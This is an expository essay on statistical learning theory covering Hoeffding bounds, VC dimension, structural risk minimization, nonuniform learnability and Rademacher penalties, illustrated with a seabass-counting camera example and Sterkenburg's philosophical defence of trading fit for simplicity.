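# Statistical learning guarantees when the learner chooses its own capacity

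## What a generalization guarantee promises and what it assumes is fixed

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. Its central problem is generalization, or how well a rule that works well on the learner's data will work on new data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the founding results in 1971, and Leslie Valiant added a closely related theory of learnability in 1984. The field's best-known results are upper bounds on the gap between a rule's error on the data it was fitted to and its error on new data.

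Those bounds hold only if someone fixes the set of candidate models before looking at the data. In practice learners, whether people or programs, often settle it later: they enlarge a model that fits badly, compare versions on the same test data, collect more examples where the model is weak, or write a new kind of model. To tell how much of the theory still holds in these cases, we need to know where each derivation relies on the set being fixed in advance.

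### Samples, errors and classes

In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) imagines a conservation project to count the European seabass passing through a river strait. An underwater camera photographs whatever moves. Software reduces each photo to two numbers, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness. People label a sample of the photos as "seabass" or "not seabass", and a learning algorithm turns the labelled sample into a classifier for future photos.

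The theory assumes that every pair of photo and label, past or future, is drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution $D$. It assumes nothing about the shape of $D$, but these are still substantial assumptions. The distribution can change if the project moves the camera to a muddier river, and the draws are not independent if fish travel in shoals so that one photo predicts the next.

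The *true error* of a model $h$, written $L_D(h)$, is the probability that $h$ mislabels a new photo. We cannot observe it, but we can compute the *empirical error* $L_S(h)$, which is the fraction of the $m$ photos in a sample $S$ that $h$ mislabels. The *hypothesis class* $H$ is the set of models the learner chooses from. For the seabass counter, $H$ might be the set of all upright rectangles in the plane of size and brightness, each of which labels the photos inside it "seabass" and the rest "not seabass".

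### One model, and then a list of models

Take a single classifier $h$ that somebody chose before drawing the sample. Each photo is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability $L_D(h)$, and the empirical error is the average of $m$ independent tosses. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding limits how far such an average strays:

$$P\big(|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

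If we set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we get a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. With 1,000 test photos and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. So if a classifier mislabels 12% of the test photos, we can say with 95% confidence that its true error is between roughly 7.7% and 16.3%. The margin doesn't depend on the classifier's complexity. It is the same for an enormous neural network as for a rectangle, provided that the classifier was finished before the test photos came in.

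That proviso is necessary because the errors behave like independent coin tosses only if $h$ does not depend on the sample. For example, a learner that memorizes returns a classifier that repeats the given label for every photo in the sample and answers "not seabass" to everything else. Its empirical error is zero on every sample. If half of all new photos show a seabass and no photo ever recurs, its true error is 50%. This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which does not apply when the classifier changes with the sample.

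The union bound extends the guarantee to a list of $N$ classifiers fixed before the data are seen. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the margin becomes $\sqrt{\ln(2N/\delta)/(2m)}$. With 1,000 test photos, the margin is about 7.3 points for 1,000 classifiers and about 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly because $N$ enters only through its logarithm.

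The wider margin holds for all $N$ classifiers at once, so it applies however the learner picks among them, even if the learner scores every one on the sample and keeps the best. The only requirement is that the list of classifiers be fixed before the learner sees the sample.

The extra three points are needed even when every classifier is guessing. Suppose 1,000 classifiers label photos by fair coin flips, so each has a true error of exactly 50%. On 1,000 test photos, such a classifier gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. Any one of them has less than one chance in a thousand of getting 550 or more right, but the best of the 1,000 will typically score near 550, or 55%. An analyst who applied the single-model margin of 4.3 points to this winner would conclude that its true accuracy is at least 50.7%, and so that it has a small but real ability to spot seabass.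 With the margin of 7.3 points, the range extends down to 47.7% and includes the true accuracy of 50%.

Neither formula depends on when the list was drawn up, so one could look at the sample, write down a classifier that fits it perfectly, declare a class containing only that classifier, and claim the margin for $N=1$. Sterkenburg discusses a version of this puzzle, which the philosophers Forster and Sober raised in 1994 for a related method of choosing statistical models. His answer is that the bounds are statements about probabilities before sampling, for a class also chosen before sampling. They therefore don't apply to a class tailored to the sample afterwards, however small it is.

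"95% confidence" describes how often the procedure succeeds over many possible samples. It does not follow that, once the sample is drawn, this particular classifier has a 95% chance of having a true error within the margin of its training error. Sterkenburg notes that drawing a conclusion about the particular classifier takes a further argument. One option, from R. A. Fisher, is that either the two errors are close or something exceptional has happened, and the exceptional can reasonably be ruled out. The other, in the style of Jerzy Neyman, is that someone who always acts on such margins will rarely go wrong in the long run.

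### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

There are infinitely many rectangles, so the union bound over models gives no useful guarantee for the rectangle class. But on any given set of photos, most rectangles contain exactly the same photos as other rectangles and so produce the same labels. The guarantee therefore depends on the number of different labellings that the class can produce, which is what *capacity* means in this field.

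The standard measure of capacity is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class of models shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, some model in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest one.

The VC dimension of rectangles is 4. Rectangles can shatter four points arranged as a diamond, because for any subset of the points, some rectangle encloses that subset and leaves out the rest. Rectangles cannot shatter any set of five points, because a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point of the five also contains any remaining point. No rectangle can therefore label a remaining point "not seabass" and the others "seabass".

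The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of VC dimension. Classifiers on the real line given by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $n$ have VC dimension $n+1$, which equals the number of coefficients. But the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have infinite VC dimension with only one parameter, $\alpha$, because curves that oscillate fast enough can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.

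A class of finite VC dimension $d$ can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings of a large sample. Sauer, Shelah and Perles, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis independently proved that the number on $m$ points is at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$, which grows like $m^d$ rather than $2^m$. For rectangles and 1,000 photos, this bound is about 42 billion, out of roughly $10^{301}$ possible labellings.

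Putting 42 billion directly into the union bound would violate the timing condition, because the list of available labellings depends on which photos were drawn and so is not fixed before the data. The proof therefore imagines a second sample of $m$ photos from the same distribution. If some model's empirical error is far from its true error, its errors on the two samples will probably differ as well. The proof then holds all $2m$ photos in place and uses fair coin flips to decide, pair by pair, which photo belongs to which sample. The list of labellings is now fixed and the coin flips are the only source of chance, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply again.

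The result is *uniform convergence*: for every margin $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ there is a sample size that suffices, whatever the distribution, for the empirical and true errors of all models in the class to lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The required size is proportional, up to constants, to

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

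Halving the margin thus takes about four times as much data.

Finite VC dimension is also necessary. Suppose a class shatters some set of $2m$ photos, and the distribution draws uniformly from this set. A sample of $m$ examples reveals at most half of the labels, and every way of labelling the rest matches some model in the class. So for any learner, some labelling gives it at least a 1/7 chance of returning a model with a true error of 1/8 or more, even though the class contains a model with no error. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, the same argument applies to every sample size.

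Together these two directions make up the fundamental theorem of statistical learning: for binary classification, uniform convergence holds if and only if the VC dimension is finite. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) lists two further equivalent conditions, that some method can learn the class and that the simplest method, returning a model with the lowest empirical error, can learn it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis linked VC dimension to uniform convergence, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected it to Valiant's notion of learnability in the 1980s. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the equivalence also holds in the noisy case, where no model in the class need be perfect.

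The theorem has a technical condition that the class must be regular enough for the probabilities in the proof to exist. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) cites a contrived class of VC dimension one for which uniform convergence fails. The theorem holds for every countable class, which covers anything a computer can represent. A more practical reservation is that the sample sizes must suffice for the worst possible distribution. Sterkenburg mentions experiments from as early as 1992 in which much smaller samples were enough.

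### Error certificates and learning guarantees

Uniform convergence delivers two things that are easy to run together. Let $\hat h$ be the model with the lowest empirical error, let $h^*$ be the model in the class with the lowest true error, and let $\varepsilon$ be the uniform margin. Then, with high probability,

$$L_D(\hat h)\;\le\;L_S(\hat h)+\varepsilon\;\le\;L_S(h^*)+\varepsilon\;\le\;L_D(h^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

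The first inequality is an *error certificate*. It bounds the true error of the returned model by a number we can compute after learning. Sterkenburg calls it a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" bound. The whole chain gives a *learning guarantee* that the returned model is nearly as good as the best one in the class, using a sample size that is known in advance and works for every distribution. This property is called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability.

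Neither a certificate nor a learning guarantee implies that the model is accurate. A valid certificate may put the error at 40%. A learning guarantee is relative to the class, so if the best rectangle mislabels 30% of photos, a learned rectangle that comes close to it will still mislabel about 30%. A class with a single member, however inaccurate, has VC dimension 0 and the strongest learning guarantee of all, because there is nothing to learn.

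For one fixed class and binary labels, uniform convergence supplies both a certificate and a learning guarantee, or neither. But a certificate can also be obtained in another way that requires much less. A learner can use a class of infinite VC dimension, train by any method, and then test the one finished model on 1,000 fresh photos, a *holdout*. The model was fixed without using those photos, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and the margin is 4.3 points. The memorizing learner would also get a valid certificate, for an error of around 50%. A learning guarantee is impossible here because, by the fundamental theorem, no number of training photos stated in advance is enough for every distribution.

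The difference arises because a certificate applies to a single model after it has been returned, so its margin may depend on which model that is. A learning guarantee must compare the returned model with the unknown best competitor, and must do so before any data exist. Structural risk minimization, which chooses among classes listed in advance, uses this difference by attaching a larger margin to models from richer classes.

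### Four freedoms

So far, someone other than the learner has decided what is on the list, how the data are drawn, and which data are kept for the final test. A learner can take over these decisions to different degrees.

A learner that chooses its own capacity has the least freedom when it must pick from a list fixed in advance. Before putting the camera in the water, the seabass team might list rectangles, straight lines and curves up to degree ten. It would then use the data to choose among them, which sets the size of the final model without changing the list.

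A learner may also choose models adaptively. The team scores a model on the holdout photos, adjusts it in response to the score, and scores it again on the same photos. This is ordinary practice. In the recipe described in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, model builders may do anything with the training set and compete for rank on a test set. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) traces the difficulty to the point where a team modifies its model because of an earlier holdout score, which makes the model depend on the holdout data. The 1,000 models that the team tried were not a list fixed in advance, because different photos would have produced different scores and led the team to try different models.

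The team may also choose how it gathers data, even when the hypothesis class is fixed. It may send only the puzzling photos for labelling, move the camera to where the classifier does badly, or keep collecting until the error looks acceptable. These choices affect the sampling itself, which we assumed was independent of anything the learner does in the coin-toss picture.

Finally, a learner may extend the list itself. Suppose the team begins on Monday with rectangles, finds that they confuse seabass with driftwood, adds a measurement of shape, and by Friday has a program that generates and tests new kinds of classifier. The VC dimension of 4 computed on Monday is still correct for rectangles, but it doesn't apply to the class that Friday's model comes from, which nobody had written down when the photos were taken.

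## Choosing among classes listed in advance: structural risk minimization

Suppose the seabass team wants a curve that separates seabass photos from the rest, but doesn't know how flexible the curve should be. If it commits to straight lines before seeing any data, even the best line may do badly. Curves of degree 50 probably include a better model, but their uniform margin is so wide that the team may not find it. Textbooks split the true error of a learned model into two parts. The *approximation error* is the true error of the best model in the class, and the *estimation error* is how much worse the learned model is than that best one. Enlarging the class can only lower the approximation error, and it usually raises the estimation error. The VC dimension gives a bound on the estimation error, but there is no comparable bound on the approximation error, which depends on the unknown distribution.

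Structural risk minimization (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, uses the data to balance a model's fit against the richness of its class. The learner lists the classes before seeing the data. A single bound then covers every model in every listed class, with a wider margin of error for models from richer classes.

### Dividing the failure probability

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives the bound as follows. Let $H_1, H_2, \dots$ be the finite or infinite list of classes, where each $H_n$ has finite VC dimension $d_n$. Let $\varepsilon_n(m,\delta)$ be the uniform margin of $H_n$ with $m$ examples and failure probability $\delta$.

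For a list of $N$ models, the union bound gave each model an equal share $\delta/N$ of the failure probability. An infinite list of classes has no equal shares, because any fixed positive share, repeated often enough, adds up to more than $\delta$. So the team gives class $n$ a weight $w(n)$, chosen before it sees the data, such that all the weights together sum to at most 1. The bound then takes three steps:

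1. Allow class $n$ a failure probability of $w(n)\delta$.
2. Apply uniform convergence to class $n$ alone. Except with probability $w(n)\delta$, the empirical and true errors of every model in $H_n$ lie within $\varepsilon_n(m, w(n)\delta)$ of each other.
3. Add up the failures. The probability that the statement in step 2 is false for at least one class is at most $\sum_n w(n)\delta \le \delta$.

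Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $n$ and every $h$ in $H_n$ at once,

$$|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\;\le\;\varepsilon_n(m,w(n)\delta).$$

A model may belong to several classes, as every straight line is also a degenerate quadratic curve. In that case the team may use the smallest of the margins. Up to a constant factor, the margin for class $n$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_n+\ln\frac{1}{w(n)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}}.$$

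The SRM rule adds this margin to each model's empirical error as a penalty. The sum is an upper bound on the model's true error, and SRM returns the model with the smallest sum. When there is only one class, the penalty is the same for every model, so SRM reduces to the older rule of returning the model with the lowest empirical error.

For a finite list of $N$ classes, the team can set every weight to $1/N$. For an infinite list, the weights must shrink towards zero, and two common choices are $2^{-n}$ and $6/(\pi^2n^2)$. The second shrinks much more slowly, so for the fiftieth class the term $\ln(1/w(n))$ is about 8.3 instead of 34.7.

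### A worked example

Finite classes make the arithmetic exact. Let class $n$ consist of the $2^{10n}$ models that strings of $10n$ bits can specify, with weight $2^{-n}$, and take 10,000 labelled photos and $\delta=0.05$. The margin is the one for a list of $N=2^{10n}$ models, with $\delta$ replaced by $2^{-n}\delta$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 2^{10n})+\ln\frac{1}{2^{-n}\delta}}{2m}}=\sqrt{\frac{11n\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

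Suppose the best fit in class 5 mislabels 12% of the training photos and the best fit in class 50 only 5%.

| | Class 5 | Class 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of models | about $10^{15}$ | over $10^{150}$ |
| Training error | 12% | 5% |
| Margin if the team had fixed this class in advance | 4.4 points | 13.2 points |
| Margin when the data choose the class | 4.6 points | 13.9 points |
| Bound on true error | 16.6% | 18.9% |

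Of these two, SRM returns the model from class 5, although its training error is more than twice as high. SRM would have returned the model from class 50 if that model's training error had been below about 2.7%.

Letting the data choose the class adds about 0.2 points to the margin for class 5 and 0.6 points for class 50, as the two rows of margins show. The increase is small because the choice adds only $n\ln 2$ to a numerator that already contains $10n\ln 2$ for the size of the class, so nearly all of the penalty on class 50 comes from its capacity. With the more slowly decaying weights $6/(\pi^2n^2)$, the increase would be about 0.2 points for both classes.

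The model from class 50 may still be the better one, because both bounds are worst-case upper limits and its true error might be 5%. With 10,000 photos, the team cannot guarantee as low an error for it as for the model from class 5. The choice also depends on the amount of data. If the training errors stayed at 12% and 5%, SRM would switch to class 50 at about 17,700 photos, since both margins shrink but the larger one shrinks by more.

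The search over classes can stop early even though the list is infinite. Once class 5 has given a bound of 16.6%, no class beyond the seventy-first can improve on it, because the margins of those classes exceed 16.6% even with a perfect fit. Sterkenburg points out that this holds in general, so on any finite sample SRM effectively works with a finite list.

### Lists of single models

The team could also let each class contain just one model. All the VC dimensions are then zero, and only the weights distinguish one model from another. Hoeffding's inequality gives

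$$L_D(h)\;\le\;L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{w(h)}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

One way to assign the weights is by description length. Fix a language in which every model has a binary description and no description is the beginning of another. If the description of $h$ has $|h|$ bits, let $w(h)=2^{-|h|}$. These weights sum to at most 1. If we toss a fair coin until the results spell out some model's description, we end on the description of $h$ with probability $2^{-|h|}$, and the probabilities of different outcomes sum to at most 1.

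With 10,000 photos, the margin is 6.0 points for a model that takes 100 bits to describe and 18.7 points for one that takes 1,000 bits. If the two have the same training error, the model with the shorter description therefore has the smaller bound on its true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David present this as a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, but they add that someone could have chosen a description language in which the 100-bit model takes 100,000 bits and the 1,000-bit model takes three. That choice would reverse the preference without changing the models or their true errors.

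They explain that the margin is narrow because the learner made a commitment before the data arrived, not because a short description makes a model generalize better. Naming one model in advance is the strongest commitment and gives the narrowest margin. Choosing a language spreads the commitment over many models, with more of it on those that have short descriptions. Any language will do, however arbitrary, as long as nobody chose it by looking at the sample.

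This version of SRM even covers the class of all programs in a language such as C++. However, the bounds in this section do not take computing time into account. A learner needs only an ordinary amount of data to choose among programs of at most 1,000 bits, but finding the best one by exhaustive search would mean trying about $2^{1000}$ programs.

### A sample size that depends on the competitor

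SRM also comes with a promise about how its model compares with others on the list. Let $\hat h$ be the returned model, from class $\hat n$, let $h$ be any other model, from class $n$, and abbreviate $\varepsilon_n(m,w(n)\delta)$ to $\varepsilon_n$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_D(\hat h)\;\le\;L_S(\hat h)+\varepsilon_{\hat n}\;\le\;L_S(h)+\varepsilon_n\;\le\;L_D(h)+2\varepsilon_n.$$

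The middle step holds because $\hat h$ minimizes the sum of empirical error and penalty. The chain resembles the one for a single class, except that the final margin is now that of the competitor's class. In the worked example, SRM comes within 9.1 points of the best model in class 5 and within 27.7 points of the best in class 50. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee an *oracle bound* because only an oracle would know which class contains the best model, and therefore how large $\varepsilon_n$ is.

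The sample sizes vary just as much. To come within 5 points of the best model in class 5, SRM needs about 33,000 photos. For class 50 it needs about 308,000, and for class 500 about 3 million. The list has no last class, so no single sample size is enough for all of them.

This is the weaker promise called *nonuniform learnability*. A class $H$ is nonuniformly learnable if there is a learning algorithm $A$ and a function $m(\varepsilon,\delta,h)$ such that, for every model $h$ in $H$ and every distribution $D$, a sample of at least $m(\varepsilon,\delta,h)$ examples gives

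$$L_D(A(S))\;\le\;L_D(h)+\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The sample size may depend on the competitor $h$, but not on the distribution. An ordinary learning guarantee requires one sample size for all competitors.

A class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension, meaning that such classes can be listed as first, second, third and so on, and together contain all of its models. Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proved this in 1994 for data that some model in the class labels perfectly, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a proof that allows noisy labels. The "if" direction follows from SRM, since the chain above turns any such list into a nonuniform learner.

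Conversely, suppose some algorithm learns $H$ nonuniformly. Put a model $h$ into $H_n$ if $n$ examples are enough for the algorithm's error to be at most 0.1 above that of $h$ with probability 0.9. Every model is in some $H_n$. If $H_n$ shattered a set of $2n$ points, then by the argument that finite VC dimension is necessary, there would be a labelling of those points that some model in $H_n$ fits perfectly but on which the algorithm has at least a 1/7 chance of an error of 1/8 or more. This contradicts the definition of $H_n$, so $H_n$ has a VC dimension below $2n$.

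The standard example is the class of polynomial separators of any degree on the real line. Polynomials of degree at most $n$ have VC dimension $n+1$, so the whole class has infinite VC dimension and no uniform learning guarantee. SRM can still learn it nonuniformly because it is the union of these smaller classes. SRM also provides a valid error certificate for the polynomial it returns, whatever its degree.

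A learner who knew the right class in advance would need only a little less data. When class $n$ has VC dimension $n$ and the weights are $6/(\pi^2n^2)$, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David find that not knowing the class raises the bound on the sample size by at most a term proportional to $2\ln(2n)/\varepsilon^2$. At $n=50$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is at most about 17% more data. The capacity of a complicated model's own class accounts for most of the data needed to compete with it.

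Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, proves a similar theorem for learners that predict one label at a time and see the right answer after each prediction. Such a learner can keep its total number of mistakes below a limit that depends only on the true model if and only if the class is a countable union of classes that each allow a fixed limit on mistakes. Lu's learner runs one predictor for each class in the union and follows the predictor with the lowest sum of past mistakes and position on the list, so position acts as a penalty. If the true model is in class $k$, whose predictor makes at most $d$ mistakes, the learner makes at most $(d+k)^2$ mistakes.

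### Classes that fail even this test

The class of all possible classifiers on an infinite set of points is not nonuniformly learnable. If it were, it would be a union of classes $H_1,H_2,\dots$ of finite VC dimension. We can choose disjoint finite sets of points $K_1,K_2,\dots$, with each $K_n$ larger than the VC dimension of $H_n$. Then $H_n$ does not shatter $K_n$, so $K_n$ has a labelling that no classifier in $H_n$ produces. Now consider a classifier that gives each $K_n$ this labelling. For every $n$, it disagrees with each classifier in $H_n$ somewhere on $K_n$, so it is not in the union.

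The argument works for any class that can label some infinite set of points in every possible way. It does not apply to polynomials, because a polynomial of degree $n$ changes sign at most $n$ times. Polynomials can fit any labeling of finitely many points, but no polynomial can alternate between the two labels across all the whole numbers.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes a class that fails the test for a different reason. Each data point is a finite set of real numbers, and each real number $y$ defines a model that labels a set 1 if it contains $y$ and 0 otherwise. Because the real numbers are uncountable, any countable list of classes that covers all these models has at least one class containing infinitely many of them. Any infinite collection of these models has infinite VC dimension. For any $k$, we can match $2^k$ of the numbers that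 define the collection's models to the $2^k$ different patterns of $k$ labels. If the $j$-th point is the set of those numbers whose pattern has a 1 in place $j$, the models shatter the $k$ points.

In practice this class is easy to learn, because a single example with the label 1 leaves only finitely many candidates for $y$. Bousquet and colleagues show that when some model in the class fits perfectly, the expected error falls exponentially with the number of examples. How soon this happens depends on the distribution, for instance on how often the label 1 occurs, so no single sample size is enough for every distribution.

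A guarantee is weaker if its rate may also depend on the distribution. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) find the best possible rates of this kind without assuming that any model fits perfectly. For every class with at least two models, the expected excess error over the best in the class falls in one of four ways as the number of examples $n$ grows: exponentially, almost exponentially, faster than $1/\sqrt n$, or arbitrarily slowly. In the last case, the excess error still approaches zero, but for any given rate, some distribution makes it fall more slowly.

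The class of all polynomial separators falls into the slowest group because its members can label any finite set of points on the line in every way. The class is still nonuniformly learnable, because SRM competes with each *fixed* polynomial at a known sample size. Learning can be slow because, for some distributions, no polynomial is the best one and each higher degree does a little better than the last. The class built from finite sets is fast to learn on each distribution but not nonuniformly learnable, so neither property implies the other.

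A guarantee in which the sample size may depend on both the competitor and the distribution is called consistency, and even memorizing can satisfy it. On a countable set of points, a learner that memorizes its data and predicts the majority label for each point will eventually come arbitrarily close to the best possible classifier. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that consistency is little evidence that a method is good. *Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability* (2025) studies another compromise, in which the guarantee may depend on how the unlabelled points are distributed but not on the model that labels them.

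### Why give up fit for simplicity?

SRM often rejects the model that fits the data best, so it needs a justification. In an earlier paper, Sterkenburg defended the more basic advice to keep the hypothesis class simple, arguing that simpler classes have better guarantees. Taken to the extreme, this advice leads to a class with only one model. In practice, our knowledge of the problem limits how small we can make the class, because a very small class requires a strong assumption about where the good models are.

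Sterkenburg (2026) argues that learners who don't know enough to settle on a small class should trade fit for simplicity, as SRM does. The argument is that they should want both a certificate and an oracle bound, and that for a class of infinite VC dimension they can have both only by making this trade.

Sterkenburg supports the first premise by proving that plain empirical error minimization cannot nonuniformly learn any class of infinite VC dimension. Let $h$ be any model, used as the competitor. For any sample size $m$, the class shatters some set of $2m$ points, and the proof uses a distribution that draws from these points uniformly. Each time a point is drawn, its label agrees with $h$ with probability 2/3, so the true error of $h$ is 1/3.

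In a large sample of $m$ draws, about 61% of the draws land on points drawn only once, and on average a third of those carry the wrong label. Because the class shatters the whole set, the model with the lowest empirical error reproduces all of these wrong labels. At each mislabeled point, it is wrong on two thirds of new examples, while $h$ is wrong on only one third.

Sterkenburg shows that for every large enough $m$ there is more than a 1/45 chance that the learned model is worse than $h$ by at least 1/48. These constants are conservative, and the same construction gives an average gap of at least 3.4 percentage points. More data does not help, since for each larger sample size there is another distribution with the same gap. SRM avoids this overfitting when $h$ is in an early class, because the models that fit the noise are in later classes with larger penalties.

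The theorem rules out one method, and Sterkenburg acknowledges that it does not rule out every alternative to SRM. A fairly direct alternative is selection on a holdout. The learner divides $m$ photos into halves, uses the first half to find the best-fitting model in each of the first $m$ classes, and returns whichever of these $m$ models has the lowest error on the second half. By the union bound, the holdout errors of all $m$ models are within $\sqrt{\ln(4m/\delta)/m}$ of their true errors, except with probability $\delta/2$. With 10,000 photos, this margin is 3.7 percentage points for every model, regardless of its class.

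As $m$ grows, this margin shrinks to zero, and the procedure performs nearly as well as any fixed model once the sample reaches a size that does not depend on the distribution. It therefore learns nonuniformly without computing a penalty for capacity. The first premise is too strong if it means that a learner must use an explicit penalty. It is more plausible if it means only that a learner must be able to reject the best fit to its training data, as holdout selection also does. For cross-validation, a related method, Sterkenburg considers a similarly weaker conclusion that one should proceed *as if* trading fit for simplicity.

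One objection to the second premise is that SRM's guarantees depend on the classes and weights that someone happened to choose. In the worked example, if the team had singled out the winning model of class 50 in advance and given it a weight of 1/2, its margin would have been 1.5 points and its certificate 6.5%. Exchanging the weights of the two classes would have changed little. The bounds would be 18.0% and 18.3%, and SRM would still choose class 5. How the team divides the models into classes can therefore matter far more than how it weights them, and the theory doesn't determine which division is right.

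The philosopher John Norton holds that when appeals to simplicity succeed in science, they do so because the chosen order of hypotheses matches facts about the subject. On this view, SRM works if the good models happen to come early in the list, and a justification that assumes they do is circular.

Sterkenburg replies that SRM is a sensible bet whether or not the order is right. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with equal weights, and class $n$ has VC dimension $n$. Minimizing the empirical error over the largest class, ignoring the division, makes the numerator of the margin $100+\ln(1/\delta)$. SRM replaces this with $n+\ln 100+\ln(1/\delta)$, where $n$ is the class of the competitor. At $\delta=0.05$, the team gains a lot if a good model comes early, since the margin for class 25 is only 56% as wide as it would be without SRM. It loses very little if a good model comes late, since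 the margin for class 100 is only about 2% wider. SRM has the narrower margin for 95 of the 100 classes.

That reply doesn't help if the good models come late and the margin for the largest class was already too wide to be useful. For this case, Sterkenburg appeals to the certificate. If SRM returns a model from an early class with a high training error, the team can conclude from the narrow margin that the model really is bad. If it returns a model from a late class, the team sees a wide margin and has reason to think that it ordered the list badly. In both cases, the team knows to start over.

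This is an advantage over consistency, which gives no such warning. It is also why the argument relies more on the certificate than on nonuniform learnability. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that only an ordinary learning guarantee is useful for deciding how much data to collect, since the nonuniform sample size depends on a best model that nobody has identified. The seabass team therefore cannot use the nonuniform sample size to set its labelling budget, but it can label the photos it can afford, run SRM and read off the certificate.

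If the team draws up a second list of classes because of how the first one failed, the second list depends on the sample, which the argument does not account for. The team would need new data for the second list, or would need to have included its classes in the first list, with their own share of the weights.

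## Letting the data set the penalty or the order of the classes

In structural risk minimization, the team chooses the classes, their weights and their capacity penalties before it sees any photos, often with little information to guide it. The team may want to use the photos to make some of these choices. Some ways of doing this keep the bound valid, but the most obvious one does not.

### Weights chosen after the fact

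Suppose the list has $2^{20}$ classes, about a million, with one model in each, and the team has 100 labelled photos. Every model guesses by coin flips, like the 1,000 classifiers in the earlier example, so its true error is 50%.

With equal weights, the margin at 95% confidence is 29.6 points for every model. The best model will typically mislabel 26 or 27 of the 100 examples, so the team's upper bound on its error is about 56%, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

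Suppose the team looks at the results first and then gives the winner a weight of 1. The weights still sum to 1, but the margin shrinks to 13.6 points and the certificate to about 40%. This certificate is false, and would be on practically every sample, not just 5% of them.

The mistake is in adding up the failure probabilities. A different sample could have produced a different winner, which would then have received the weight of 1. Over all possible winners, the allowed failure probabilities sum to $2^{20}\delta$, or about 52,000, and a bound above 1 on a probability is vacuous. The team has in effect given every model a weight of 1. This makes all the penalties equal, so SRM just minimizes the empirical error over the union of the classes. If that union has infinite VC dimension, Sterkenburg's theorem applies, and the team loses the oracle bound as well as the certificate.

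How much harm this does depends on how many classes could have been selected. For 100 classes, equal weights add $\ln 100\approx4.6$ to the numerator of the margin, and a team that claims a weight of 1 for the selected class leaves this term out. The omission is minor when the classes have a VC dimension of 50, but the missing term is most of the penalty when each class contains a single model. A valid method has to include the logarithm of the number of options or show that the sample leaves fewer options than the list contains.

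### Penalties estimated from the sample

A less drastic step is to keep the list and its order but measure the capacity of each class on the team's photos. The VC dimension measures capacity for the worst possible distribution, and capacity may be much lower for the team's distribution. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, and Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, proposed measuring capacity by how well a class can fit random labels.

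The team keeps its $m$ photos, replaces their labels with coin flips, and finds the model in $H_n$ that makes the fewest mistakes. It repeats this many times and averages the lowest error. If the average is $e_n$, the penalty is $R_n=1-2e_n$. A class that can only guess gets a penalty of 0. A class that can fit any labels gets a penalty of 1, which makes the bound worthless. The usual formula is

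$$R_n=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\max_{h\in H_n}\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)\neq y_i\}\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Such random signs are known as Rademacher variables, and $R_n$ is a *Rademacher penalty*. The two descriptions agree because a sign of $+1$ amounts to flipping a label, and labels flipped at random are coin flips.

The class of all classifiers is an extreme case, because its VC dimension is infinite. Suppose that size and brightness could take any values but that only 50 combinations occur in this river, all equally often. With 10,000 photos, each combination appears about 200 times. The best classifier on random labels follows the majority label for each combination and still gets about 47.2% wrong, so the penalty is only 5.6 points. The team gets this small penalty without needing to know anything about the river.

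The justification is close to the proof of uniform convergence, except that coin flips on the actual photos replace the worst-case count of labellings. On average over samples, $R_n$ is at least as large as the biggest amount by which true error exceeds empirical error in the class. Replacing one photo changes $R_n$ by at most $2/m$, so its value on a single sample is unlikely to be far from its average over samples.

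Bartlett and colleagues take the best-fitting model $\hat h_n$ from each class and return the one with the smallest value of

$$L_S(\hat h_n)+R_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{m}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error of the returned model exceeds this value by at most $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2m)}$, which is 4.4 points for 10,000 photos at 95% confidence. This bound is an error certificate. In the river with 50 combinations, if the class of all classifiers is first on the list, its certificate is about 10 points above its training error.

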